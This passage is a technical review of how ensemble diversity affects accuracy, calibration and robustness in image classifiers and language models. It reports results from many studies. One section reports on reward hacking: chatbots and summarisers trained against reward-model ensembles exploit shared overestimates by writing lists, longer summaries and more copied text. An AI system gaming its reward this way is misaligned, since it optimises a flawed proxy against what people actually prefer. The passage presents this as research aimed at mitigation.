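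CLIP-S was also better at classes of human-made objects, while the ResNet-50 was better at animals and other natural classes. Networks that differed in architecture also specialised, but not by groups of classes. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that the split between human-made and natural classes comes from CLIP's separately collected training data.

Once temperature scaling has put the two models' confidences on the same scale, using this specialisation to weight them adds almost nothing. Weighting the ResNet-50 more heavily on natural classes and CLIP-S more heavily on human-made ones raised accuracy from 80.42% to 80.45%, or fewer than 15 additional images classified correctly. Equal weights were also about the best fixed weights for the pair, probably because the confidences were already on the same scale.

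In another experiment, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested whether the networks learn different features, the internal values the final layer uses to make its decision. They joined the features of two networks, ranked them with a measure of diversity, and fitted a linear classifier to the top ones. The classifier needed 2,304 features to reach 76% accuracy when the networks differed in seed, 1,392 when they differed in architecture, and 512 when they differed in training data.

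Pairing can also fail when one member is much stronger. MPL, a network that Google trained partly on unlabelled images, is 90.2% accurate on ImageNet, and averaging it with the ResNet-50 lowers this to 89.0%. Their error inconsistency is 17.4% and their accuracies differ by 13.7 points, so the average would have to classify about 89% of the inconsistent images correctly to match MPL alone. It classifies about 82% correctly, the same rate as the ALIGN pair. When the gap is smaller, adding several weaker networks can help. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started with BiT at 82.9% and added only networks below 77.5%. Their best ensemble of this kind reached 86.7%.

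All of these results are on ImageNet test images, which are in-distribution for the ResNet-50. The paper has no corrupted, re-collected or otherwise shifted test set. Its only other test trains a new linear layer on labelled images from Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object. The best joined features scored 91.4% and the best single model 90.7%. This is evidence about transfer to a new task with labels, not about distribution shift. The appendix mentions that Roy and colleagues (2022) improved a skin-disease classifier on shifted data with an ensemble that mixed losses and datasets.

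### Fine-tuning one checkpoint several times

Few people can pretrain a network like CLIP themselves. The easy way to build an ensemble is to download one set of pretrained weights (a checkpoint) and fine-tune it several times with different seeds. The seed then changes little beyond the starting weights of the new final layer, the order of the training images and the random augmentation.

*Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to expect little diversity among members that share a pretrained model. Networks trained from different random weights reach different basins of the loss, but Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stay in one basin. This tendency has exceptions, such as the 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues.

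Mustafa and colleagues measured what pretraining adds using 19 image classification tasks with only 1,000 training images each. Seven use ordinary photographs, four use specialised images such as satellite or medical pictures, and eight involve identifying the structure of a scene, such as the number of objects. All the networks were ResNet-50s pretrained on JFT. For each ensemble, they fine-tuned 60 networks and used greedy selection to choose up to 15.

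They pretrained 15 "generalist" networks on all of JFT with different seeds. They also made 244 "experts" by training networks further on one slice of JFT each, such as a branch of its label hierarchy. For a new task, they ranked the pretrained networks by how well an image's nearest neighbours in feature space predicted its label, kept the best 15, and fine-tuned each with four settings.

| What varies | All 19 tasks | Photographs | Specialised | Structure |
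|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one network) | 70.6% | 77.8% | 83.6% | 57.9% |
| Fine-tuning seed | 74.9% | 78.5% | 85.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning hyperparameters | 75.6% | 80.1% | 85.6% | 66.6% |
| Pretraining seed (generalists) | 76.5% | 81.3% | 86.2% | 67.7% |
| Pretraining data (experts) | 76.4% | 82.2% | 85.6% | 66.8% |
| Generalists and experts together | 76.8% | 82.6% | 85.8% | 67.2% |

Varying only the fine-tuning seed gave 4.3 of the 6.2 points that the best ensemble in the table gained over a single network. Almost all of the gain from seeds came on the specialised and structure tasks. On photographs, where the pretrained features already fit well, fine-tuning seeds added less than 1 point, while different pretraining added 3.5 to 4.8.

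The pretraining ensembles also used four fine-tuning settings per network, so the fairer comparison is with the ensemble whose fine-tuning hyperparameters varied. Varying the pretraining seed added 0.9 points over that ensemble, and the full mixture added 1.2. The gains are modest, but the 95% intervals do not overlap.

Each expert is made by training the same generalist for two more passes over part of JFT, so the experts share most of their training. They still did about as well as generalists pretrained from separate seeds. When Mustafa and colleagues picked pretrained networks at random instead of by nearest neighbours, accuracy fell, most of all on photographs, so variety alone was not enough. In their largest pool, with about 2,000 candidates of four sizes, they found no clear relation between the number of kinds of network in an ensemble and its accuracy.

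### Pretraining seeds against fine-tuning seeds in reward models

The cleanest comparison of pretraining seeds with fine-tuning seeds comes from language models. Developers often fine-tune a language model, called a reward model, to score responses by how much people would like them, and then train a chatbot or summariser to get high scores from it. This training causes a distribution shift, because the system drifts towards responses that are unlike any that people rated and that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward hacking.

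Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained the language model T5 from scratch with five seeds. Each seed set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model as a reward model with five more seeds, producing 25 reward models per task at each of three model sizes. On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 points.

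The reward models disagreed once the responses were selected for a high score. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a reward model picks the highest-scoring of $n$ responses. With 16 summaries to choose from, two of the largest reward models picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% of the time if they did not. Models that shared a pretraining seed also shared some overestimates. With 64 summaries, the one a model scored highest received an average score of 2.88 from that model, 2.63 from models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, and 2.35 from models fine-tuned from other checkpoints.

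Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models and averaged their scores. The table shows the share of prompts on which the response the ensemble picked beat an ordinary response from the same system, as judged by a larger reward model.

| Task and size of reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
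| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles with different pretraining seeds beat ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds in all six comparisons, by 1.1 to 3.6 points. The judge learned from the same human preferences as the models it judged, so it may share their errors. When PaLM 2, a separate language model, judged the largest models, different pretraining seeds were still significantly better on summaries but not on dialogue. On a third task, which rewarded factually accurate summaries, both kinds of ensemble did about equally well.

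Neither kind of ensemble stopped reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue system against a pretraining-seed ensemble, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the human-rated responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original. The systems trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which made errors less likely. Training against each member separately produced the same patterns, so the members all rewarded them. All the members were trained on the same preference data and extrapolated in the same direction far from it.

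Pretraining several large models takes a lot of compute, and later work on reward models has mostly tried to use less. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists ensembles that share one backbone and differ only in their final layers, ensembles that fine-tune small add-on matrices (LoRA), and methods that average the parameters of several reward models into one. These designs give up the independent pretraining that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

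### Tests on natural shifts

For image classifiers, Mustafa and colleagues ran the most direct test. They fine-tuned JFT backbones on ImageNet and built two ensembles, one that varied the fine-tuning hyperparameters of a single generalist and one that varied the slice of JFT each member had specialised in. They selected members of both ensembles greedily on ordinary ImageNet images, whereas Zaidi and colleagues used corrupted images in their architecture searches.

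The shifted sets were ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, two sets of video frames, ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because ResNet-50s misclassified them) and ImageNet-R (images such as drawings, toys and tattoos). The ensemble of experts was slightly more accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. It was 2.2 points more accurate on average on the shifted sets, with clear gains on all but one.

The study reports the ensembles' accuracy under shift, but not their calibration or the accuracy of individual members. Some of the 2.2 points may therefore come from experts that were individually more robust. The comparison also lacks an ensemble of independently pretrained generalists, which would show whether varying only the pretraining seed helps under shift.

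Members can also differ in whether they were trained for robustness. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) compare a standard model with a robust one. A standard model learns any pattern that predicts the label in the training data, including spurious ones such as the background of a photograph. A robust model is trained in a way that discourages this, for instance by removing spurious features or by changing only a small part of a pretrained network. It usually does better than the standard model on shifted data and worse on in-distribution data.

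Their method needs no shifted images. It fits a temperature to each model on in-distribution data so that average confidence matches accuracy, then averages the two models' probabilities. The table shows mean accuracy over 11 natural shifts, including changes in country, style and the subtypes within a class.

| | In-distribution | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust model | 86.8% | 72.3% |
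| Average of the two, each calibrated first | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The ensemble beat both of its members, in distribution and under shift. It gained 9.3 points over the standard model under shift, but the robust model by itself accounts for 7.1 of those. Averaging added the other 2.2 points and recovered the in-distribution accuracy that the robust model had lost.

Kumar and colleagues explain when this works, using a simplified model in which the two members rely on independent clues to the label. If both members are calibrated, adding their logits is at least as accurate in-distribution as any other way of combining their outputs. Without calibration, an overconfident member can dominate the sum.

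Under shift, the result depends on what happens to the spurious clue:

- **The clue disappears.** A network learns to recognise bears by the shaggy mane of the sloth bear, and the new photographs show polar bears. In the simplified model, the standard member then expresses no preference between classes, so the ensemble gives the same answers as the robust member.
- **The clue weakens.** Some signs of wealth in satellite images are specific to one country and less common in the next. The standard member still contributes a little correct information, so the ensemble can beat the robust member.
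- **The clue reverses.** It now points to the wrong class, and the standard member is confidently wrong. The ensemble's accuracy then falls between those of its members.

The third outcome appeared in three benchmarks built so that the spurious clue reverses. On data like these, the robust model alone is the better choice. The 11 natural shifts mostly resembled the first two cases, which suggests that reversals are less common in practice, although 11 datasets is a small sample. The two members differ in training method but not necessarily in backbone, so the result supports combining different training methods more than combining different pretrained networks.

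Other researchers try to choose the best networks from a model zoo, a large collection of pretrained networks. Dong, Muhammad and colleagues (2022) did this in *ZooD* for domain generalisation, where a classifier trains on several kinds of image, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, and must handle a kind it has not seen. Their zoo had 35 networks, and they tested on seven datasets.

Their method holds out each training domain in turn, fits a simple linear classifier to a network's features on the other domains, and scores how well it predicts the labels in the held-out one. The score also includes a term for how much the features shift between domains. Networks that rely on clues specific to one domain get low scores. This ranking took as little as 0.27 GPU hours, compared with 2,662 for fine-tuning every network, and it uses only the labelled domains the user already has.

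Dong and colleagues join the features of the top-ranked networks into one long list, rather than averaging the networks' predictions as an ensemble normally does. They then estimate the probability that each feature is informative and fit a single classifier on top. They report that joined features beat the best single network in most cases, but that joining them without selection adds noise. Their method raised the previous best accuracy from 46.5% to 50.6% on DomainNet, their hardest dataset, and from 70.6% to 85.1% on Office-Home.

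These comparisons are with earlier methods, so the gains come from access to better backbones, better selection among them and joining their features. Most of the 14.5-point gain on Office-Home probably comes from the backbones, because it is far larger than any gain from combining members in the other studies of shifted images here.

### Errors that separately built models share

Language models built separately by different organisations, with their own data, architectures and training methods, often still make correlated errors on multiple-choice tests. A vote among such models would be very accurate if their errors were independent.

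*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With three wrong options available, independent guesses would have agreed much less often.

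Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together, but this is only part of the explanation. The 15 models had an average accuracy of about 0.75, and the vote was nearly 10 points better than that and beat 11 of them. It lost to the four strongest because it gave models that scored below 0.6 the same weight as the best one. A majority vote also ignores confidence, the information that let the ResNet-50 and ALIGN resolve their inconsistent images. They do not report a vote among only the four strongest models.

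They also note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" answers that no vote can recover. This number means little, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer on $1 - 0.75^{15}$, or 98.7%, of the questions.

Some shared errors come from the test. No ensemble could reliably answer four of the ten hardest questions, because two referred to a document missing from the prompt, one depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent for the training data, and one had a contradiction in an answer option.

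Larger comparisons find the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, using 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another. Pairs agreed well above chance, and more often when the models shared characteristics. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both missed. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly stated connection, the figure was 99.87%.

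More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. One possible reason is that the questions strong models get wrong are disproportionately ambiguous, mislabelled or misleading, which leads these models to the same wrong answer. If so, replacing weak members with strong ones improves the average member but reduces how much voting can improve on it.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared the answers of 37 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test of more than 12,000 questions with up to ten options each. All 37 models missed 160 of the questions. If each model had picked one of the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On seven of the 160 questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer.

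None of these three studies tests distribution shift, and voting on multiple-choice questions differs from averaging an image classifier's probabilities. Language models from different developers are also trained more alike than one might expect, because most learn to predict the next word from overlapping web text. A pair of them may therefore be more like two supervised ImageNet networks with different architectures than like a ResNet-50 paired with ALIGN.

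## Stronger members or more diverse members

An ensemble improves when its members get better or disagree more, but strong networks tend to agree, and most ways of making networks disagree also make them worse. Abe and colleagues (2023) ran two large studies of this trade-off. In one they trained networks to disagree, and in the other they combined separately trained networks that already differed.

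### Rewarding disagreement during training

The study of trained disagreement covers 574 ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. Each has four members of the same architecture (three on ImageNet), which train together with an extra term in the loss. The simplest of the four terms tested is the Jensen gap $G$, the average member loss minus the ensemble's loss, with a weight $\gamma$:

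$$\mathcal L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ell(f_m,y) + \gamma\,G = (1+\gamma)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ell(f_m,y) - \gamma\,\ell(\bar f,y).$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary training of a deep ensemble. A negative $\gamma$ rewards diversity and a positive one penalises it. At $\gamma = -0.5$, the members' own losses and the ensemble's loss count equally. At $\gamma = -1$ only the ensemble's loss counts, so the members train like parts of one large network. The other three terms use the variance of the true-class probabilities or a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. (The paper's general formula for these three has a sign error. As printed, a negative $\gamma$ would penalise diversity, the opposite of what the text describes.)

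A negative $\gamma$ weakens the pressure on each member to correct its own mistakes. For NLL, a small increase in member $m$'s true-class probability $f_m$ lowers the average member loss at a rate of $1/f_m$ and the ensemble's loss at a rate of $1/\bar f$, apart from a common factor of $1/M$. If a member gives the true class a probability of 0.1 and the ensemble's average is 0.7, the rates are 10 and 1.4. Putting more weight on the ensemble's loss therefore makes the training loss fall less when a member learns an image that the others already get right.

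Abe and colleagues compared each ensemble's accuracy with that of ordinary deep ensembles and counted a change only if it exceeded two standard errors. Their small networks were ResNet-8 and LeNet, and their large ones included ResNet-18, VGG-11, WideResNet-28-10 and DenseNet. The counts come from the paper's appendix.

| | Worse | No clear change | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks, diversity rewarded | 12 | 7 | 66 |
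| Large networks, diversity rewarded | 82 | 38 | 14 |
| Small networks, diversity penalised | 46 | 33 | 3 |
| Large networks, diversity penalised | 40 | 78 | 37 |

Rewarding diversity helped 78% of the small-network ensembles and hurt 61% of the large-network ones. Penalising diversity usually did not harm the large networks. For small networks, the results also depended on the diversity term. The variance term helped in all 20 runs, while one of the Jensen–Shannon terms helped in 10 of 23 runs and hurt in 11.

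On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.5% accuracy with ordinary training. Accuracy was 71.1% and 70.2% when diversity was rewarded at $\gamma = -0.5$ and $\gamma = -0.9$, and 71.4% when it was slightly penalized ($\gamma = 0.1$). These are single runs without error bars. The large CIFAR-10 ensembles showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10.1, so rewarding diversity did not help under that mild shift either.

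### What the reward does to confident, correct predictions

Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to how many images a network already classifies correctly and confidently. Disagreement can be harmless on an image where the members are unsure, because one member's probability for the correct class can rise while another's falls. A probability already near 1 has no room to rise. The table shows how NLL changes when two members are made to differ.

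| Image | True-class probabilities | Average member loss | Jensen gap | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, members agree | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Uncertain, members differ | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0.693 |
| Confident, members agree | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Confident, members differ | 0.99 and 0.80 | 0.117 | 0.006 | 0.111 |

The extra disagreement does not raise the ensemble's loss on the uncertain image, but it multiplies the loss by eleven on the confident one, where the gap barely grows.

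Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the test images on which rewarded ensembles disagreed most. The reward could have worked if that disagreement had fallen mainly on images the ensemble would otherwise get wrong. The result was the same for small and large networks, but large networks make many more confident, correct predictions that the reward can spoil. An ensemble of ResNet-50 networks makes about 55% of its ImageNet predictions with a confidence above 0.9, and about 95% of those are correct.

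If this explanation is right, the harm should disappear where outputs have no upper limit, because one member's overestimate can then cancel another's underestimate. Large networks trained with squared error instead of NLL did improve with a diversity reward in 12 of 16 runs. Label smoothing reduced the harm but did not remove it.

The reward shifts gradually from helping to hurting as networks get larger. On tabular data rather than images, it helped networks with two layers of 32 units. With eight layers of 512 units, a moderate reward helped but a strong one hurt, and with eight layers of 1,024 units, the reward hurt.

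Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found the same trade-off in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They trained members with a term that rewards diversity. Disagreement rose at every model size, but the members became worse, which largely cancelled the benefit.

Methods that use extra data are the main exception. Abe and colleagues list eleven methods or studies that train members together to differ on the training set. Seven of these had no reported improvement over an ordinary deep ensemble, although some of the seven mainly save compute. The five listed methods that use additional data all had reported improvements, mostly of one to three points or on a narrower measure. Extra images probably help because the members can learn to disagree on them while still getting the training set right.

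### Mixing architectures or using larger members

The other study in the 2023 paper involves no reward, so it avoids this damage. Abe and colleagues collected 206 separately trained networks for CIFAR-10, covering 31 architectures, and 98 for ImageNet, covering 92. They grouped the networks into bands by performance and built each heterogeneous ensemble from four networks drawn at random from the same band. This gave 1,050 heterogeneous ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, which they compared with 22 homogeneous ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet. They tested all the ensembles on in-distribution images and on shifted ones, from CINIC-10 for the CIFAR-10 networks and ImageNet-C for the ImageNet networks.

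Among ensembles whose members had the same average NLL, the heterogeneous ones usually had a slightly lower ensemble NLL. Abe and colleagues report that better members gave a far larger gain, although they show both gains only in plots. The best ensembles had the best members and very little diversity, on both in-distribution and shifted data. Strong architectures such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 made very similar predictions, while the predictions of weak ones such as AlexNet and VGG-11 differed a lot.

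Part of this result follows from the design. AlexNet and ResNet-152 are about 20 points apart in ImageNet accuracy, and no mixture of architectures could make up for a difference that large. The study shows that diversity is a poor criterion for choosing among networks of very unequal quality. It is weaker evidence about choosing among several good networks, because it drew members at random from a performance band and did not look for ones whose errors complement each other. The ImageNet comparison between mixed and identical architectures is also weak, because it includes only three homogeneous ensembles.

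Whether ensembles improve through stronger members or more diverse ones depends on the capacity of the members. Abe and colleagues trained deep ensembles of ResNets with between a sixteenth and four times the usual number of channels. The ensembles improved steadily with width. Diversity rose at first, then fell, and beyond a certain size all of the improvement came from better members. In a simpler family of classifiers on handwritten digits, the turning point came when a single classifier could fit its training data perfectly. Theisen and colleagues found the same threshold for the benefit of voting. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, behave like the small networks, and the best forest was also the most diverse.

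### When weaker members win

Ensembles with weaker members sometimes outperform ensembles with stronger ones, as in Zaidi and colleagues' ImageNet-16-120 experiments and the ensemble that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues built around BiT.

The more a member's errors differ from the others', the weaker it can be without making the ensemble less accurate. A partner that is $d$ points weaker lowers the members' mean accuracy by $d/2$, and the gain from combining the two has to make up for that. The pairs that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues formed with a ResNet-50 can be used to estimate how much weaker than a second ResNet-50 a partner could be before the pair was no more accurate than two ResNet-50s.

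| How the partner differs | Gain over the members' mean | Break-even shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.95 points | – |
| Hyperparameters | 1.40 points | about 1 point |
| Architecture (Inception-V3) | 2.50 points | about 3 points |
| Data and objective (ALIGN) | 7.40 points | about 13 points |

These figures are rough, apply to in-distribution images, and rest on the assumption that the gain stays the same as the partner gets weaker. They still show why the conclusions differ, since a new source of training data makes up for a large loss of quality and a change of architecture only for a small one. Abe and colleagues' pools contained networks trained for the same task on the same dataset, and their review lists ensembles with different training data among the few that beat ordinary deep ensembles.

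The networks of Zaidi and colleagues learned from shared data, so something else must explain their result. The networks were small and lightly trained, which fits the finding that diversity helps more when members have low capacity. Shu and colleagues trained their networks more heavily and found no advantage for varied architectures on clean CIFAR-100. But capacity is probably not the whole explanation, because the ensembles of Zaidi and colleagues had about 8% error on clean CIFAR-10, only slightly worse than the roughly 6% of the ResNet-18 ensembles that a diversity reward harmed.

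How the diversity arises also seems to matter. A reward for disagreement affects how every member trains on every image. An architecture search lets each network train as well as it can, and greedy selection then adds a weaker one only if it helps the ensemble. For their tests on shifted data, Zaidi and colleagues also selected members using corrupted images, whereas Abe and colleagues selected theirs without any shifted images.

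### One larger network instead of several

If stronger members matter more than diverse ones, a single large network might do as well as an ensemble. Abe and colleagues (2022) compared ensembles of four small networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a residual network with more channels per layer.

| Members of the ensemble | Test data | Ensemble accuracy | Single wide network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.26% | 94.28% |
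| Four ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10.1 | 86.10% | 86.26% |
| VGG-11 networks | CIFAR-10 | 93.44% | 94.32% |
| VGG-11 networks | CINIC-10 | 67.88% | 68.84% |

The ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and the wide network also had nearly identical Brier scores, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. Both improved on a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images. Abe and colleagues computed how much each lowered the Brier score on every image, and the correlation between the two reductions was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. When they replaced either model with another of similar accuracy, the resulting patterns were not statistically distinguishable from these.

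On these shifted sets, the wide network matched the ensemble without any diversity. It was chosen to match the ensemble's performance, though, and compute was not held equal. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that calibration tends to get worse as model size increases, but the near-equal Brier scores give no sign of this for the WideResNet.

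Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did hold the budget equal, for language models that predict the next piece of text. The compute needed to train such a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the amount of training text. For the cost of four models, one can train a single model with four times the parameters on the same text, or one with twice the parameters on twice the text. The ensemble wins if its loss is lower, which means that

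$$\text{Jensen gap} > \text{average member loss} - \text{loss of the larger model}.$$

Most of their ensembles of two or three models had a higher loss than the larger model. The difference generally shrank as the models grew, because disagreement falls more slowly with size than the loss does. By their estimates, doubling the parameters lowers disagreement by 5% to 13% and the reducible part of the loss (the part that a perfect predictor would avoid) by 11% to 20%. If these trends continue, ensembles will overtake larger models at some size, but this extrapolation depends on an uncertain estimate of how much of the loss is reducible.

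Some ensembles have already outperformed the larger model on specialised text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested models on music notation, chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs, which are unlike the training data of some of the models. The models' disagreement on this text could be several times as high, which raises the left side of the inequality. This is their most relevant result for distribution shift, but it concerns next-token probability, not classifier accuracy.

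Ensembles do better than single larger models when the training data are fixed and compute is plentiful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited every model to 200 million tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). As they increased the size of carefully tuned single models, the fitted loss curve levelled off at 3.43. As they added members to ensembles of 300-million-parameter models, the loss levelled off at 3.34, and three members were enough to beat the single-model limit. A larger network can extract only so much from the same text, while independently trained networks may learn different features of it.

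The best individual models did not make the best members for these ensembles. With more passes over the data and less regularisation, each member overfitted more, but the loss that the ensemble approaches as it grows fell from 3.34 to 3.27. The added diversity outweighed a moderate loss of individual quality. Kim and colleagues measured the loss on text from the same distribution as the training text, so this result is not evidence about performance under shift.

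*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) estimates a compute threshold above which training a second model is the best use of the budget. A third becomes worthwhile at about 3.4 times that threshold. Both thresholds grow almost quadratically with the amount of data, so ensembling is worthwhile only when compute is very large relative to the data. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) finds in a simplified model that widening one network is better at low budgets and ensembling is better at high ones. However, widening is better at high budgets too if the single network may become much wider and the ensemble is limited to 32 members.

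### Networks trained for each kind of ensemble

The four kinds of ensemble need about the same compute to run, since each requires one pass through every member, but they need very different amounts to train. The table assumes five members.

| Source of difference | Networks to train |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 5 |
| Hyperparameters (hyper-deep ensemble) | Every trial of the search, plus up to 25 |
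| Architecture search | A few hundred |
| Existing backbones | None to pretrain, and from none to several dozen to fine-tune |

*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) describes hyper-deep ensembles, a method from Wenzel and colleagues, as a combination of random search over hyperparameters, greedy selection and different starting weights. If greedy selection keeps up to $K$ settings, retraining each with $K$ seeds adds at most $K^2$ networks to those trained in the search. With 100 trials and five members ($K = 5$), the total is at most 125 networks.

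A hyperparameter ensemble needs less extra computation than it seems to, because it reuses the tuning trials that someone building a deep ensemble usually discards after tuning a single network. *TabPack* (2026), which introduces an efficient way to train hyperparameter ensembles for tabular data, compares three options at each of several time limits: the new method, an ensemble chosen greedily from the networks that had finished training, and the best single configuration found by ordinary tuning. Averaged over 17 datasets, the new method performed strongly across a wide range of time limits, and the greedy ensemble was a decent alternative. This evidence comes from the method's developers.

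An architecture search is harder to justify for large networks. Abe and colleagues estimate that training takes an average of 3 hours of compute for one of their CIFAR-10 networks and 48 hours for an ImageNet network. At that rate, five ImageNet networks take 240 hours and a pool of 300 takes 14,400. Zaidi and colleagues searched over much smaller networks, which keeps the compute manageable, but these networks are also in the size range where diversity is most useful.

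Existing backbones provide large differences between members for the least additional compute, because another organisation has already done the pretraining. A zero-shot model such as ALIGN needs no further training. Mustafa and colleagues fine-tuned 60 networks for each ensemble, but on only 1,000 images per task. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) points out that fine-tuning and running several very large backbones can still take a prohibitive amount of compute.

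Fredsgaard and Schmidt note that tuning for the ensemble instead of for one network requires training a whole ensemble for each setting, so trying ten values of a regularisation setting takes 50 networks instead of ten plus a final ensemble of five. Using the ensemble's validation loss to decide when to stop training takes almost no extra compute if the members train in parallel. Choosing one temperature for the whole ensemble also takes almost no extra compute. In their experiments on image, graph, tabular and text classification, tuning the ensemble jointly generally matched or improved on tuning its members separately, and the benefits were clearest for these two steps.

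Sharing part of the training among ensemble members saves compute but removes much of their diversity. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models from a common starting point, then trained copies on the remaining data in different orders. Their fitted curve predicts that copies separated halfway through training disagree about 63% less than fully independent models. Fine-tuning only LoRA matrices from a late checkpoint reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four.

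Distillation instead reduces compute at inference by training one network to reproduce the ensemble's predictions. Kim and colleagues distilled eight language models into one model the size of a single member, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement in loss. They still had to train all eight models first.

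## Whether diversity on familiar data carries over to shifted data

People choosing ensemble members usually have labelled examples only from the familiar distribution. They can measure the members' accuracy and disagreement on that data, but must guess both for shifted data. Diversity would be especially valuable if it made an ensemble more accurate on shifted data than its in-distribution accuracy predicts.

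### Effective robustness

If one plots many single networks with in-distribution accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other, the points often lie close to a line. Miller and colleagues (2021) called this pattern accuracy-on-the-line. The fit is better after a probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{in-distribution accuracy}) + b.$$

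Effective robustness, a term from Taori and colleagues, is a model's shifted accuracy minus the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for it.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fitted a line with slope $a = 0.946$ and intercept $b = -0.309$ to the probit-transformed ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracies of 50 networks. On this line, a network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet should have about 64.0% on ImageNetV2. If it has 67%, its effective robustness is 3 percentage points, the difference between its actual and predicted accuracy.

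An ensemble can gain accuracy on shifted data without being effectively robust. If averaging raises ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 78%, the line predicts a rise from 64.0% to 66.3% on ImageNetV2. Diversity adds effective robustness only if the ensemble's ImageNetV2 accuracy exceeds 66.3%.

### Where ensembles fall relative to the line

Abe and colleagues (2022) tested whether ensembles rise above the line of single networks. They collected 137 CIFAR-10 networks with 32 architectures and 78 ImageNet networks, each with a different architecture, and trained more networks themselves. Their homogeneous ensembles combined four networks with the same architecture but different seeds. They did this for ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. For the heterogeneous ensembles, they grouped the collected networks by in-distribution accuracy and drew four at random from a group.

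Abe and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on the shifted sets CIFAR-10.1, CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10-C, and ImageNet networks on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C. They applied the idea of effective robustness to classification error, NLL, Brier score and the root of the expected squared calibration error. This last measure squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root.

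The table shows how well one straight line fits 93 single networks and 274 ensembles together on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, without a probit transform. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that every point lies on the line.

| Metric | $R^2$ of the common line |
|---|---|
| Classification error | 0.995 |
| NLL | 0.989 |
| Brier score | 0.989 |
| Root squared calibration error | 0.111 |

For the first three metrics, ensembles did better than their members on shifted data, but only by about as much as a single network with the same in-distribution score would. Homogeneous and heterogeneous ensembles both followed the same trend as the single networks, and so did the less compute-intensive substitutes that Abe and colleagues tested, such as MC dropout.

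The evidence on calibration is weaker. On ImageNet, the networks split into two groups, one with low and one with high calibration error under shift, so there is no single trend against which to compare ensembles. Abe and colleagues found that ensembles were no better calibrated under shift than single networks with similar in-distribution calibration. The one exception they found using the ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) was on CIFAR-10.1, where ensembles had somewhat lower ECE than single networks with the same in-distribution ECE.

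The appendix also gives identical fit statistics for CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10.1, so at least one set must be wrong. The plots for both test sets show the same overlap between ensembles and single networks.

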